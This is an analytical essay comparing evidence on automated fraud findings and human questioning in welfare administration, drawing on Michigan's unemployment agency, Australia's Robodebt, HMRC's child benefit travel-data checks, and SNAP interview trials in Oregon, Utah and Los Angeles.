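People also could not easily correct mistakes by phone. The state auditor found that about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered, according to Undark.

### What the state's reviews found

In 2016 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency and the U.S. Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 fraud findings made by software and reversed 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then turned to cases with some staff involvement, and by May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

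The agency published the final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| Findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by software, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final | 22,589 | 44% |

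Writers have often used the 93% figure to describe the whole episode. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 findings. The completed review reversed 43,928 findings, or 70% of the total, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

The gap between 85% and 44% could easily come from differences other than staff involvement. In the agency's records, "staff involvement" meant that an employee had edited the file. That employee might have opened the case, clicked to show that no reply had arrived, or applied the same logic trees as the software. An examiner opened Cahoo's case, but the fraud finding still followed from her failure to return the form. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described cases with staff involvement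 as including contact with the claimant, but for someone like Cahoo, that contact may have been a message she never read.

The agency's own figures leave the number of automated cases uncertain. In its final review, it placed 64% of the unappealed findings in the software group. But in the lawsuit that led to the full review, it had estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have resulted from what the plaintiffs called auto-adjudication.

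The reviewers' own rules also raised the reversal rate. In the full review, examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The Department of Labor had found that most of the software-decided cases it looked at were of this kind. These reversals establish that the state agency lacked evidence of fraud, which was reason enough to withdraw the accusations, but not that every person was honest, because someone who cheated and ignored the form would also have had the finding reversed.

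Suppose 85% of the people in the software group never replied, everyone in the staff group did, and staff judged no better than software. If reviewers reverse every finding against people who didn't reply and 45% of the rest, they will reverse about 92% of the findings in the software group and 45% in the staff group. These made-up numbers roughly reproduce the gap between the first two rows of the table with no contribution from human judgment. The real groups weren't divided this sharply, but cases weren't assigned to them at random, and the agency has not published separate reversal rates for people who replied and people who didn't.

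Reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. The same case can therefore involve both a wrongful award and a wrongful denial, and reversing the fraud finding corrects only the denial.

### Faulty rules and missing facts

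The May 2017 figures are more informative than the gap between the groups because the agency published its reasons for reversing the 6,872 findings with staff involvement. The case counts below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases | Share of all 14,454 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 | 34% |
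| New information from contacting the claimant | 15% | 1,030 | 7% |
| Information that arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 520 | 4% |
| No overpayment in the first place | 5% | 340 | 2% |
| Case returned by the hearing system | 0.5% | 30 | 0.2% |

Contacting claimants therefore accounts for about 1,030 reversals, or 7% of the cases reviewed, and abandoning a faulty rule accounts for nearly five times as many. Another 4% of cases needed only a paper review of documents that had arrived late.

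The comparison somewhat understates the value of questioning, though. The agency averaged wages because it did not know which weeks people had worked, but claimants often know this. Asking them before the finding and checking their answers against payslips might have prevented many of the 4,950 averaging errors. The 7% also reflects contact made years after the events, when some people had moved or lost their papers. The agency did not publish how many claimants it tried to contact, so we can't work out how often a successful conversation changed the result.

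However, the agency could reverse most of the averaging cases without questioning anyone. The Department of Labor had disallowed the method, so reviewers dropped the fraud finding unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency said employers were often hard to persuade to do. This was quick and protected honest people, but it did not distinguish them from people who had worked while claiming benefits, so it presumably cleared some of those too. Reviewers could have told the two groups apart with weekly wage records or a well-aimed question.

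A better wage rule also cannot show whether someone lied. A claimant who reported take-home pay instead of gross pay may have been overpaid, and the wage records would look the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate. The Department of Labor criticised the agency for finding wilful misrepresentation without having staff assess credibility and intent. The case for talking to people is stronger for judging intent than for counting the weeks they worked, although their answers about intent are also harder to verify.

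Michigan's reforms changed both the rules and the questioning, so it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to either. From August 2015, trained staff made all fraud findings and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the agency also agreed to keep collecting wage records that it could match to particular weeks, send findings by post as well as email, and write clearer forms.

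### How Robodebt replaced the officer's inquiries

Before Australia automated the work, it had a procedure that dealt with the averaging problem. The Department of Human Services (DHS) matched people's declared earnings against tax data and selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely and the discrepancy was largest. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. This account comes from the overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report on Robodebt, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

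The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. DHS now treated the employer's total in the tax data as its main evidence. If that total differed from what a person had declared, DHS sent a letter asking for an explanation. When the person didn't explain the discrepancy, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the employment period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid. The initial plan was to use this process for 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 14 times as many a year as officers had reviewed.

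Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her employer's total for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system therefore treats her as having failed to report $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed, and DHS asks her to repay money she was entitled to.

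Averaging could also miss real overpayments. A man on benefits all year might secretly work for two fortnights and earn $1,300 in each. Averaged over the year, his earnings come to $100 a fortnight. If recipients may earn that much without losing benefits, the system would find no debt. An officer with the employer's payment records could have detected his overpayment and seen that the woman owed nothing.

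Australian law bases entitlement on people's actual income in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with this rule. The government continued the practice until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay the money, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

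### Who had to produce the evidence

Recipients could still respond under Robodebt, but the burden of proof shifted to them. Previously, an officer had to establish a debt, and the Department of Human Services had legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt required recipients to disprove the debt or face a demand, initially with a 10% penalty added.

Recipients were often in a worse position than DHS to find the evidence. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. An officer with legal power to demand records would have had fewer of these difficulties.

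DHS also made it hard to ask for help. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the commission thought this should have warned DHS that most recipients would end up with averaged debts. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76% of those subject to the online system, though some of them may really have owed something.

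Many Robodebt letters went to old postal addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, so their silence was poor evidence of anything. People who did answer could also be assessed wrongly. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their earnings over a stated period. Some confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year, and nobody warned them that the system would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. DHS needed to know when people had earned the money, which it could not work out from the total.

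Having officials in the process was not enough to prevent this. In a manual version that DHS ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Later, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission heard evidence that the benefits agency refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. A claimant who could explain the discrepancy but had lost the documents might therefore reach an official and still not get the debt reviewed. Under the old procedure, an officer could have checked the explanation with the employer.

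This history does not provide a before-and-after error rate for human questioning, because the officers had handled the files with the largest discrepancies, Robodebt covered a far wider range, and DHS changed the standard of evidence when it removed the officers. An automated system that wrote to employers for fortnightly records could have avoided much of the harm without officers talking to recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both human and technical changes, including more face-to-face support for vulnerable recipients and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

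Officials nevertheless presented the opportunity to respond as a remedy for averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, senior officials at the Department of Social Services dismissed the lawyers' earlier warning by claiming that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this claim untrue because the proposal had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and it ran for more than two years afterward. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of the department's officials had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

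## Britain's child benefit checks with travel data

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. More than 14,000 of them were still eligible. As in Australia, the agency had dropped a check by experienced staff and left people to prove their own case. But HMRC began correcting the problem within weeks. The effects are also easier to measure than those of Robodebt because the National Audit Office counted the outcomes of this rollout and an earlier pilot.

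The comparison is between stopping a payment after a data match and making a final decision after the claimant has had a chance to respond. HMRC says neither step was automated, because staff followed guidance when stopping each payment and weighed the evidence themselves. In practice, a match that passed a few basic checks was normally enough to stop a payment.

### The pilot

A parent who claims child benefit for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child turns 16. Families who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some don't report the move. In 2024 HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants to compare with airline passenger data. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Airlines collect these data before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The trial also used only flight data, so someone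 who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned.

Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll data for signs of a continuing job in Britain. This took judgment because a pension from a former employer also appears in the data but is weak evidence of where someone lives. The check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, stopped payment immediately in each case and asked for evidence of residence.

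At first HMRC also invited these claimants to telephone interviews. Few attended, perhaps partly because many had left the country, and it dropped the interviews during the pilot.

HMRC eventually judged 61% of the people it investigated ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It took the high rate as support for stopping payments immediately. But 1,411 eligible claimants had lost their payments during the enquiry. Including the people removed by the payroll check, 46% of the matches were for eligible people. The campaign group Open Rights Group argued in evidence to Parliament that HMRC should have added safeguards in response to this figure but instead removed one.

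### A longer form and a missing check

HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with experienced tax-credit staff. When they weren't available in time, it used temporary staff, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office data also covered absences over five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

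The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes the case of one affected mother in Belfast. HMRC wrote to her that she had left for Italy on 19 May 2025 and that it had no record of her return. She had flown home through Dublin and crossed the land border, where nobody checks passports. Unlike Michigan's questionnaire, the letter specified the disputed fact, so she knew what she had to explain.

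She could have done so in a sentence, but HMRC's form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. Some families who move to Europe keep their right to child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC had found in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. That information was irrelevant for someone who had been on holiday, yet HMRC sent the form to everyone with a flagged trip to these countries, who it believes were the majority.

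People who had travelled elsewhere received a form with 18 questions, but could skip most of them by declaring that they had been away for less than eight weeks. Someone who had spent a week in New York therefore had far less paperwork than someone who had spent a week in Rome.

HMRC also asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Some claimants had no return ticket because they had not travelled. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she should have flown to Portugal. Either woman could have explained this in a short call, and a hospital could have confirmed it.

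### How many claimants were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting everyone whose match HMRC investigated, including people the payroll check removed. The figures are from April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll checks | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
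| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The share of people who were eligible or whom the payroll check removed rose from 46% to 59%. In the rollout, HMRC ran that check only after problems had emerged. It then restored 5,327 payments, 38% of all those it restored, without needing an answer from the claimant. HMRC could have avoided stopping most of these payments by running the check first.

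An earlier payroll check might have identified even more claimants with jobs, because some had probably proved their eligibility before HMRC brought the check back. But the new version was simpler than the pilot's and favoured the claimant, so it may also have restored payments to some people who had moved. HMRC trained its new staff to run it within weeks, which suggests it could have used a similar check from the start.

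The other 8,829 eligible claimants are better evidence for the value of contacting people. Payroll data don't cover self-employed people or parents without jobs, who have to show another way that they live in Britain. The National Audit Office does not say how many did so by telephone rather than with documents. Its press summary refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, a figure that seems to count only this group.

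HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout by February 2026. Weekly calls rose from about 4 for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September to 19 by early November. These calls, along with complaints from members of Parliament, alerted HMRC to problems that also affected people who hadn't called.

The clearest example was Northern Ireland, where HMRC investigated 826 claimants and found 744 of them eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) quotes an HMRC official who thought the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the pattern. HMRC has since excluded Northern Irish claimants who left through Ireland from the checks, which protects them without anyone having to question them.

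### Asking before or after payment stops

In an internal report that The Detail obtained, HMRC officials justified stopping payments first by saying that this protected public money and prompted claimants to get in touch.

The second argument has some merit, because someone who has just lost £27 a week has more reason to call than someone whose payments continue. Staying silent after losing the money is therefore better evidence that someone has left the country than ignoring a letter.

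Most of HMRC's findings of ineligibility seem to rest on a travel record and a lack of response. According to Marks's figures, by the end of December 2025 HMRC had found 12,800 people eligible and 1,000 ineligible, with 10,000 cases still open. By late July 2026 the totals were 14,400 and 9,300, with about 100 open, so HMRC had judged more than four-fifths of those 10,000 people ineligible. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from January, Marks said the open cases were people who had not responded to letters or calls and whom HMRC deemed to have left the country.

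The delay also made the early results misleading, because eligible people tend to answer quickly, while HMRC waits months before closing the cases of people who don't answer. In January Marks reported that HMRC had found just under 5% of the claimants ineligible, and the committee's chair said this was "a lot of pain to have gone through". By the end of February, the ineligible share of closed cases was 41%. HMRC had also made recording errors in the interim figures, which it corrected in March, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

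Some of the people HMRC judged ineligible were eligible. The ineligible total fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. Others may never have noticed the mistake. Parents with high incomes can keep a claim open but opt out of receiving the money, so they would not see their payments stop. HMRC excluded this group only in the later redesign.

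Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have cost fairly little. At 2026 rates, a month's child benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost roughly £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so the delay would have cost 2% or 3% of that. About 14,400 eligible claimants would have had a month to respond before losing any money.

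### Confirmation by telephone

Around the end of October 2025, HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone without documents. Marks called this "a very high-trust model" and said that HMRC restored claims based on a phone call or any other contact it could get.

HMRC initially attributed the drop in the ineligible share, from 54% to 38%, to this telephone option. The larger number of payroll removals accounts for part of the drop. But even without those removals and the cases still open, the share falls from 61% in the pilot to about 51% in the rollout.

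On the favourable reading, telephone contact prevented wrongful denials. Some eligible people could not find old tickets or get a doctor's letter in time, and the pilot may have cut off people like them. If 51% was the true rate in both groups, about 400 of the pilot's 2,245 findings of ineligibility were wrong. At least one eligible claimant from the pilot waited until May 2026, about 17 months after it ended, for HMRC to confirm their eligibility.

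On the unfavourable reading, phone calls led HMRC to make wrongful awards. A parent living in Spain can also notice a missing payment, call HMRC and falsely claim to live in Britain. If the pilot's 61% was the true rate in both groups, HMRC missed about 1,900 ineligible people in the rollout, more than a fifth of the 8,829 it confirmed as eligible outside the payroll check.

The National Audit Office thinks the change probably lowered the standard of evidence and made it easier to confirm eligibility. This fits either reading, since a lower standard helps honest people without documents as well as people who lie. Both errors could also have occurred at once. If using the telephone led to 1,900 more approvals, the share found ineligible would be the same whether 1,800 of those people were eligible or only 100.

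The two groups may also have differed from the start. Over five years, the data would pick up more people who had lived abroad and since returned, and more parents whose child was born after the absence. That would lower the ineligible share even if HMRC had not changed its standard of evidence. Northern Ireland explains little of the difference, because leaving it out raises the rollout's ineligible share by only about one percentage point. The longer form probably raised the ineligible share, since some eligible people may have given up on it.

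Wrongly stopping the benefit is also more likely to be discovered than wrongly resuming it. An eligible parent who loses the benefit can ask HMRC to reconsider, but a parent abroad whose payments resume has no reason to contact HMRC again. HMRC is also planning steps to avoid investigating the same people again for the same risk. This is reasonable for honest families, but it could mean that a false answer given by telephone goes undiscovered for years.

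HMRC could measure wrongful awards by checking where a random sample of people who confirmed by telephone were living at the time, for example through school records. If about 5% were ineligible, a sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about two percentage points. To find out how many people it had wrongly cut off, HMRC would need a similar sample of those it judged ineligible, including those who never replied.

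A randomised experiment would be better still. Letting some callers confirm by telephone alone and requiring others to send a document as well would show how many ineligible people the document requirement stops and how many eligible people fail to meet it. Breaking down the existing results by whether a case was settled by payroll check, telephone, documents or a failure to reply would also help, but it wouldn't show which decisions were correct.

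In late October, HMRC opened about 370 enquiries as a comparison group for a different question, with a basic payroll check, a shorter letter and no immediate suspension. The National Audit Office's comparison excludes them. Even if HMRC published their outcomes, the effects of the three changes would be hard to separate.

### The redesign and its first results

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week and raised this to 100 in the second half of April. Claimants now have a month to respond before their payments stop, and those who don't respond have another month before HMRC decides. Staff check payroll records first. The travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC also removes cases where the child was born after the parent's absence.

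The first form now has 15 questions. People who were away for less than eight weeks, or never travelled, can sign a declaration instead of answering most of them, but they must still provide evidence. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors. It asks only for travel documents and bank statements, which claimants can send online. It sends the form with more than 70 questions only to people whose first answers suggest they may qualify under the agreement with the EU. An agency using paper forms can thus do some of what a good interviewer does, by asking a question only when an earlier answer makes it relevant.

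During the first few months, a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff also called and texted claimants to offer help and find out whether they had understood the process.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but notes that the earlier figure includes people whom HMRC would now exclude. Without the payroll removals, the first rollout's share was about 51%, so the improvement may come almost entirely from restoring the payroll check. The new figure could still change a lot, because about 84% of the cases were open and people who never reply take longest to close. Marks does not give the number of eligible people who missed the first letter and lost payments anyway, which would most directly show whether asking first worked.

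In November 2025, the Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the inquiry page for the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*. The Public Accounts Committee later opened its own inquiry into how government can manage the risks of trying new anti-fraud methods, and invited written evidence until 3 July 2026.

HMRC now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that it forecast in 2024. It is considering using a longer period of travel data to make up some of the difference, with a safeguard for parents who were absent before their child benefit award. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) puts child benefit fraud and error at £270 million for that year, the same as the year before. Marks expects the residency checks to affect the accounts from 2027–28.

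## Food-assistance interviews in Oregon, Utah and Los Angeles

SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, normally requires officials to interview every household before it first receives benefits and again at renewal, even if nothing in the application looks doubtful. From September 2012 to November 2013, Oregon and Utah dropped this interview for about a fifth of their caseloads. Rowe, Gothro and colleagues (2015) evaluated the trial for the federal government in *Assessment of the Contributions of an Interview to SNAP Eligibility*.

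The trial compares interviewing every applicant with calling or writing to applicants only when something is missing or unclear. Where the interview wasn't required, anyone who wanted one could still have it. Officials handled the cases either way, so the trial does not compare software with people.

### How the two states ran the trial

Utah chose households at random from the whole state, and the same workers dealt with both groups. Oregon dropped the interview at five sites and compared changes there with those at five similar sites. A difference in Oregon could have another cause, such as the local job market, so Utah's results deserve more weight.

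Because of a programming mistake, Utah's software gave households in the interview group another one-in-five chance of moving to the group without interviews each time they reapplied. Rowe and colleagues analysed every household in its original group, which preserves the randomisation but probably makes the effects look smaller than they were.

The states also differed in what officials could learn without an interview. More than 80% of Utah's applicants used an online form that led them through each question, and workers could search 21 government databases. In Oregon most people handed in a paper form at an office. Front-desk staff there began checking the forms for gaps and oddities, such as expenses listed with no income.

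According to staff records, Oregon's officials interviewed 25% of the trial households anyway and contacted 21% with specific questions. In Utah the figures were 4% and 9%. Some workers never filled in these records, so the true figures are probably higher. In both states, officials most often contacted households to ask about earnings.

### Who gained and who lost

Utah approved 57% of applications with the interview and 57% without it. In Oregon the approval rate fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. But among households that reported earnings, the approval rate fell by 4.1 points in Utah and 5.3 in Oregon. The table below uses counts from Rowe and colleagues to show outcomes per 1,000 applications in Utah. Unlike their main estimates, it does not adjust for small differences between the groups.

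| Outcome in Utah | Interview required | No interview |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, earnings reported | 235 | 214 |
| Approved, no earnings reported | 335 | 357 |
| Refused for missing a step | 260 | 244 |
| Refused because income was too high | 75 | 86 |
| Refused for other reasons | 95 | 99 |

Without the interview, approvals per 1,000 households fell by 21 among those reporting earnings and rose by 22 among the rest. Part of this shift could come from households not mentioning their earnings, because 11 fewer per 1,000 reported any when nobody interviewed them. Even if all 11 had earnings and officials approved them all, that would still leave a loss of about 10 approvals among households reporting earnings and a gain of about 10 among the rest.

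Households with earnings have to prove more, and staff can tell them in an interview which documents to send. Staff in both states said that applications from self-employed people and students were especially hard to handle on paper. Rowe and colleagues also talked to 38 people whom the states had refused for missing a step. Most thought an interview was valuable, and those who had not been offered one were more often confused about what the agency wanted. Several first heard from the agency when they received the letter refusing them. The group is small and unrepresentative, but its accounts are consistent with the fall in approvals. They also suggest that interviews help by giving applicants information as well as getting it from them.

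For other households, the interview was one more step they could miss. In Utah, procedural denials fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of all refusals, while refusals for excess income rose by 2.3 points. In the table, that is 16 fewer procedural denials and 11 more refusals for excess income. Some people who would have missed the interview probably earned too much to qualify, and officials now read their applications and refused them for that reason. If so, some procedural denials had been the right decision, though only by accident.

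The finding of no overall change in approvals is also less certain than it looks. In a footnote, Rowe and colleagues report that approvals were 2.3 points higher without the interview in a check on part of the Utah sample, though they describe the results of their checks as largely unchanged. Because the programming mistake blurred the difference between the groups, the interview may have reduced approvals somewhat more than the main figure suggests.

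### What people mentioned only when asked

In Utah, 31.4% of applicants who had to have an interview reported earnings, compared with 30.3% of those who did not. Applicants were randomly assigned, so it is unlikely that one group really had more jobs. The difference is the trial's best evidence that interviews elicit information, with about one applicant in 100 disclosing earnings because of the interview. In Oregon the difference was 4.1 points, but the two groups there may have differed in other ways.

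The undisclosed earnings were probably small. Among people in Utah who reported earnings, the average was $57 a month higher without the interview, which would be expected if people with low earnings had stopped reporting them. Rowe and colleagues suspect the undisclosed earnings came from informal work, since Utah's caseworkers could find wages from regular employers in their databases. Average benefits were about the same with and without the interview.

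Interviews can also reveal facts that help the applicant. Some SNAP recipients must take part in an employment programme unless they are exempt, and officials often learn of an exemption by talking to the recipient. During the trial, several Oregon workers noticed more households losing benefits for not taking part. When people from these households called or came in to ask why, staff realised that they were exempt and reopened their cases. The evaluators couldn't check how often this happened, because the state's data did not identify the people affected.

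A good form can sometimes collect the same information as an interview. SNAP lets households deduct some housing costs from their income, which can raise their benefits. Without the interview, the share of applicants claiming this deduction fell by 2.7 percentage points in Oregon but rose by 1.5 points in Utah. Rowe and colleagues suggest that Utah's online form may have captured housing costs more completely. Most people have no reason to conceal their rent, so a clear online question may be enough. Some may have reason to conceal cash earnings, and even Utah's form did not fully replace the interview for those.

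### The evidence on errors

Rowe and colleagues conclude that dropping the interview did not seem to increase errors and may have reduced them. If that were right, it would seriously weaken the argument that questioning people improves accuracy. The evaluation measured the share of cases with an error and the share of benefit money that the state overpaid or underpaid.

| Measure and period | Trial cases | Official state rate |
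|---|---|---|
| Utah, cases with errors, 2012 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Utah, cases with errors, 2013 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Utah, money paid wrongly, 2012 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Utah, money paid wrongly, 2013 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Oregon, cases with errors, before the trial | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Oregon, cases with errors, 2013 | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Oregon, money paid wrongly, before the trial | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Oregon, money paid wrongly, 2013 | 5.3% | 4.0% |

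The last row shows that Oregon's trial offices paid out a larger share of their money in error than the state as a whole, although the main text of the evaluation describes both error rates as lower in both states. The two-page summary from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports a lower payment error rate only for Utah.

The evidence that Oregon's trial offices improved depends on their high error rate before the trial, when they still interviewed everyone. That rate, 12.5%, comes from 34 errors in 272 cases, all from one short period. If the rate was unusually high in that period, it could have fallen without any change in policy. The share of cases with errors fell significantly more than the official rate did, but the fall in money paid wrongly was not statistically significant.

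Utah's figures don't benefit from the random assignment, although they look stronger. The state's reviewers telephoned trial households during a few months of each year. The evaluators compared the results with the official reviews, which were done mostly in person and throughout the year. If a visit reveals more than a phone call, the trial cases would seem more accurate even if they weren't. The evaluators could have solved this problem by having a random sample of the households that had been interviewed telephoned too, but they did not.

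Telephone reviews may not always find fewer errors. In Oregon, before the trial, they found more errors in the trial offices than the official reviews found across the state, but this may be because those offices made more mistakes.

A small part of the Utah data could have provided a fairer comparison. In 2013 the official reviewers happened to check 110 cases from the trial group. Rowe and colleagues combined these with 288 telephone reviews and reported seven errors in total, without saying which type of review found them. The official reviewers' error rate for the 110 trial cases could therefore be anywhere from zero to 6.4%, depending on how many of the seven errors they found, compared with 3.6% for the state.

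Telephone reviewers may also have missed the errors that interviews are best at preventing, because someone who leaves a cash job off the form can also fail to mention it by phone. The payment error rate also excluded errors of $50 or less for eligible households, so small undisclosed earnings might not have counted even if a reviewer had found them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns wrongful denials. The reviewers, like Britain's, checked only claims in payment, so they could not count wrongful denials, and the trial cannot show whether interviews made them more or less common. Refusing more complicated cases could also lower the measured error rate, because the remaining cases would be simpler. That effect was probably small here, because households with earnings made up 35.9% of Utah's active trial cases and 36.5% of the others.

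### When the interview causes the refusal

Evidence from California is much clearer about the harm an interview can do. In 2018 and 2019, Los Angeles County refused 33.7% of SNAP applications because the applicant had missed the interview, and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible. As in most states, the county scheduled the interview without asking when the applicant was free, then mailed the appointment letter, which did not always arrive in time. People who missed the call often had trouble reaching the office to reschedule.

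*SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff, 2024) describes an experiment with 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles. The county randomly assigned them to one of two interview procedures. Under the usual procedure, applicants got an appointment letter, along with texts and emails telling them to expect a call. The others got the number of a new call centre, which they could call for an interview whenever it suited them.

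Five days after applying, 27% of the people with the flexible option were receiving benefits, compared with 14% of the others. Much of this gap arose because people with the flexible option were approved sooner. By day 30, when the county has to refuse anyone who has not had an interview, the gap was about 6 points. It shrank to about 2.5 points by day 90, as people the county had refused reapplied and were approved.

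Everyone in the Los Angeles experiment still needed an interview, and the county still checked their documents, so the additional people it approved had met the same requirements as anyone else. The rise in approvals is therefore good evidence that the fixed appointment had led to wrongful denials. For every 1,000 applicants, the fixed appointment kept about 60 apparently eligible people from getting benefits within the first month, and about 25 were still without them after three months.

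These 60 people are a minority of those who miss interviews. If the county refused a third of the people with fixed appointments for missing an interview, as it did in 2018 and 2019, the extra approvals equal about one in six of those refusals. Some of the others refused were probably eligible too, since a call centre doesn't help people who never read the message or can't get through. Others may have found work and lost interest. The experiment does not show how many people were in each group.

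Interview timing also matters for people who already receive benefits. In San Francisco, households must renew each year by the end of a calendar month, and the county randomly assigns their interview dates within that month. Homonoff reports that households with the latest dates were 20% less likely to renew successfully than those with the earliest. A late interview leaves only a few days to reschedule or find a missing document, compared with up to four weeks after an early one.

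Because the dates were random, both groups should have contained the same share of ineligible households. The extra refusals must therefore have mostly affected people who would have kept their benefits with more time. Most came back later, but about a quarter of those who lost benefits only because of the date stayed off the programme long term. Households that lost benefits because of the date missed an average of $550 in benefits in the first year.

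Making the interview easier raised approvals in Los Angeles, but removing it did not raise them in Utah. Utah had already adopted something like the Los Angeles reform, giving applicants 30 days to call a state-wide centre at a time of their choice during business hours. Moving from a fixed appointment to a flexible one may therefore remove much of the harm, leaving less to gain from abolishing the interview. The places and years differ, so this is only a plausible reading. Utah also still refused about a quarter of applicants for missing some step, whether or not it required an interview, and the people the evaluators spoke to mostly blamed the documents.

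### Interviewing only some applicants

Staff in Oregon and Utah wanted to choose whom to interview, rather than interview everyone or no one. Most thought people renewing their benefits could often do without an interview, because the state already had their basic details. They thought new applicants and people with complicated circumstances, such as self-employment or homelessness, were more likely to need one.

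The results partly support them. Suppose Utah had interviewed only households that reported earnings on the form. If the changes in the table carried over, it would have kept the approvals those households lost in the trial and also added the approvals other households gained. That would be 10 to 22 more approvals per 1,000 applications than if it had interviewed everyone, depending on how much of the change was relabelling. Nobody has tested this rule, and it would not interview the one applicant in 100 who mentions earnings only in an interview, because the form would show none.

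Renewals seem a better place to cut back on interviews, at least in a state with good records. Without the interview, Utah households with earnings were 0.9 percentage points more likely to have their renewal approved. Among households joining the programme, the share that had left it within the previous three months fell by 2.9 points. In Oregon, where people filled in the full application again, households with earnings were 3.1 points less likely to have their renewal approved.

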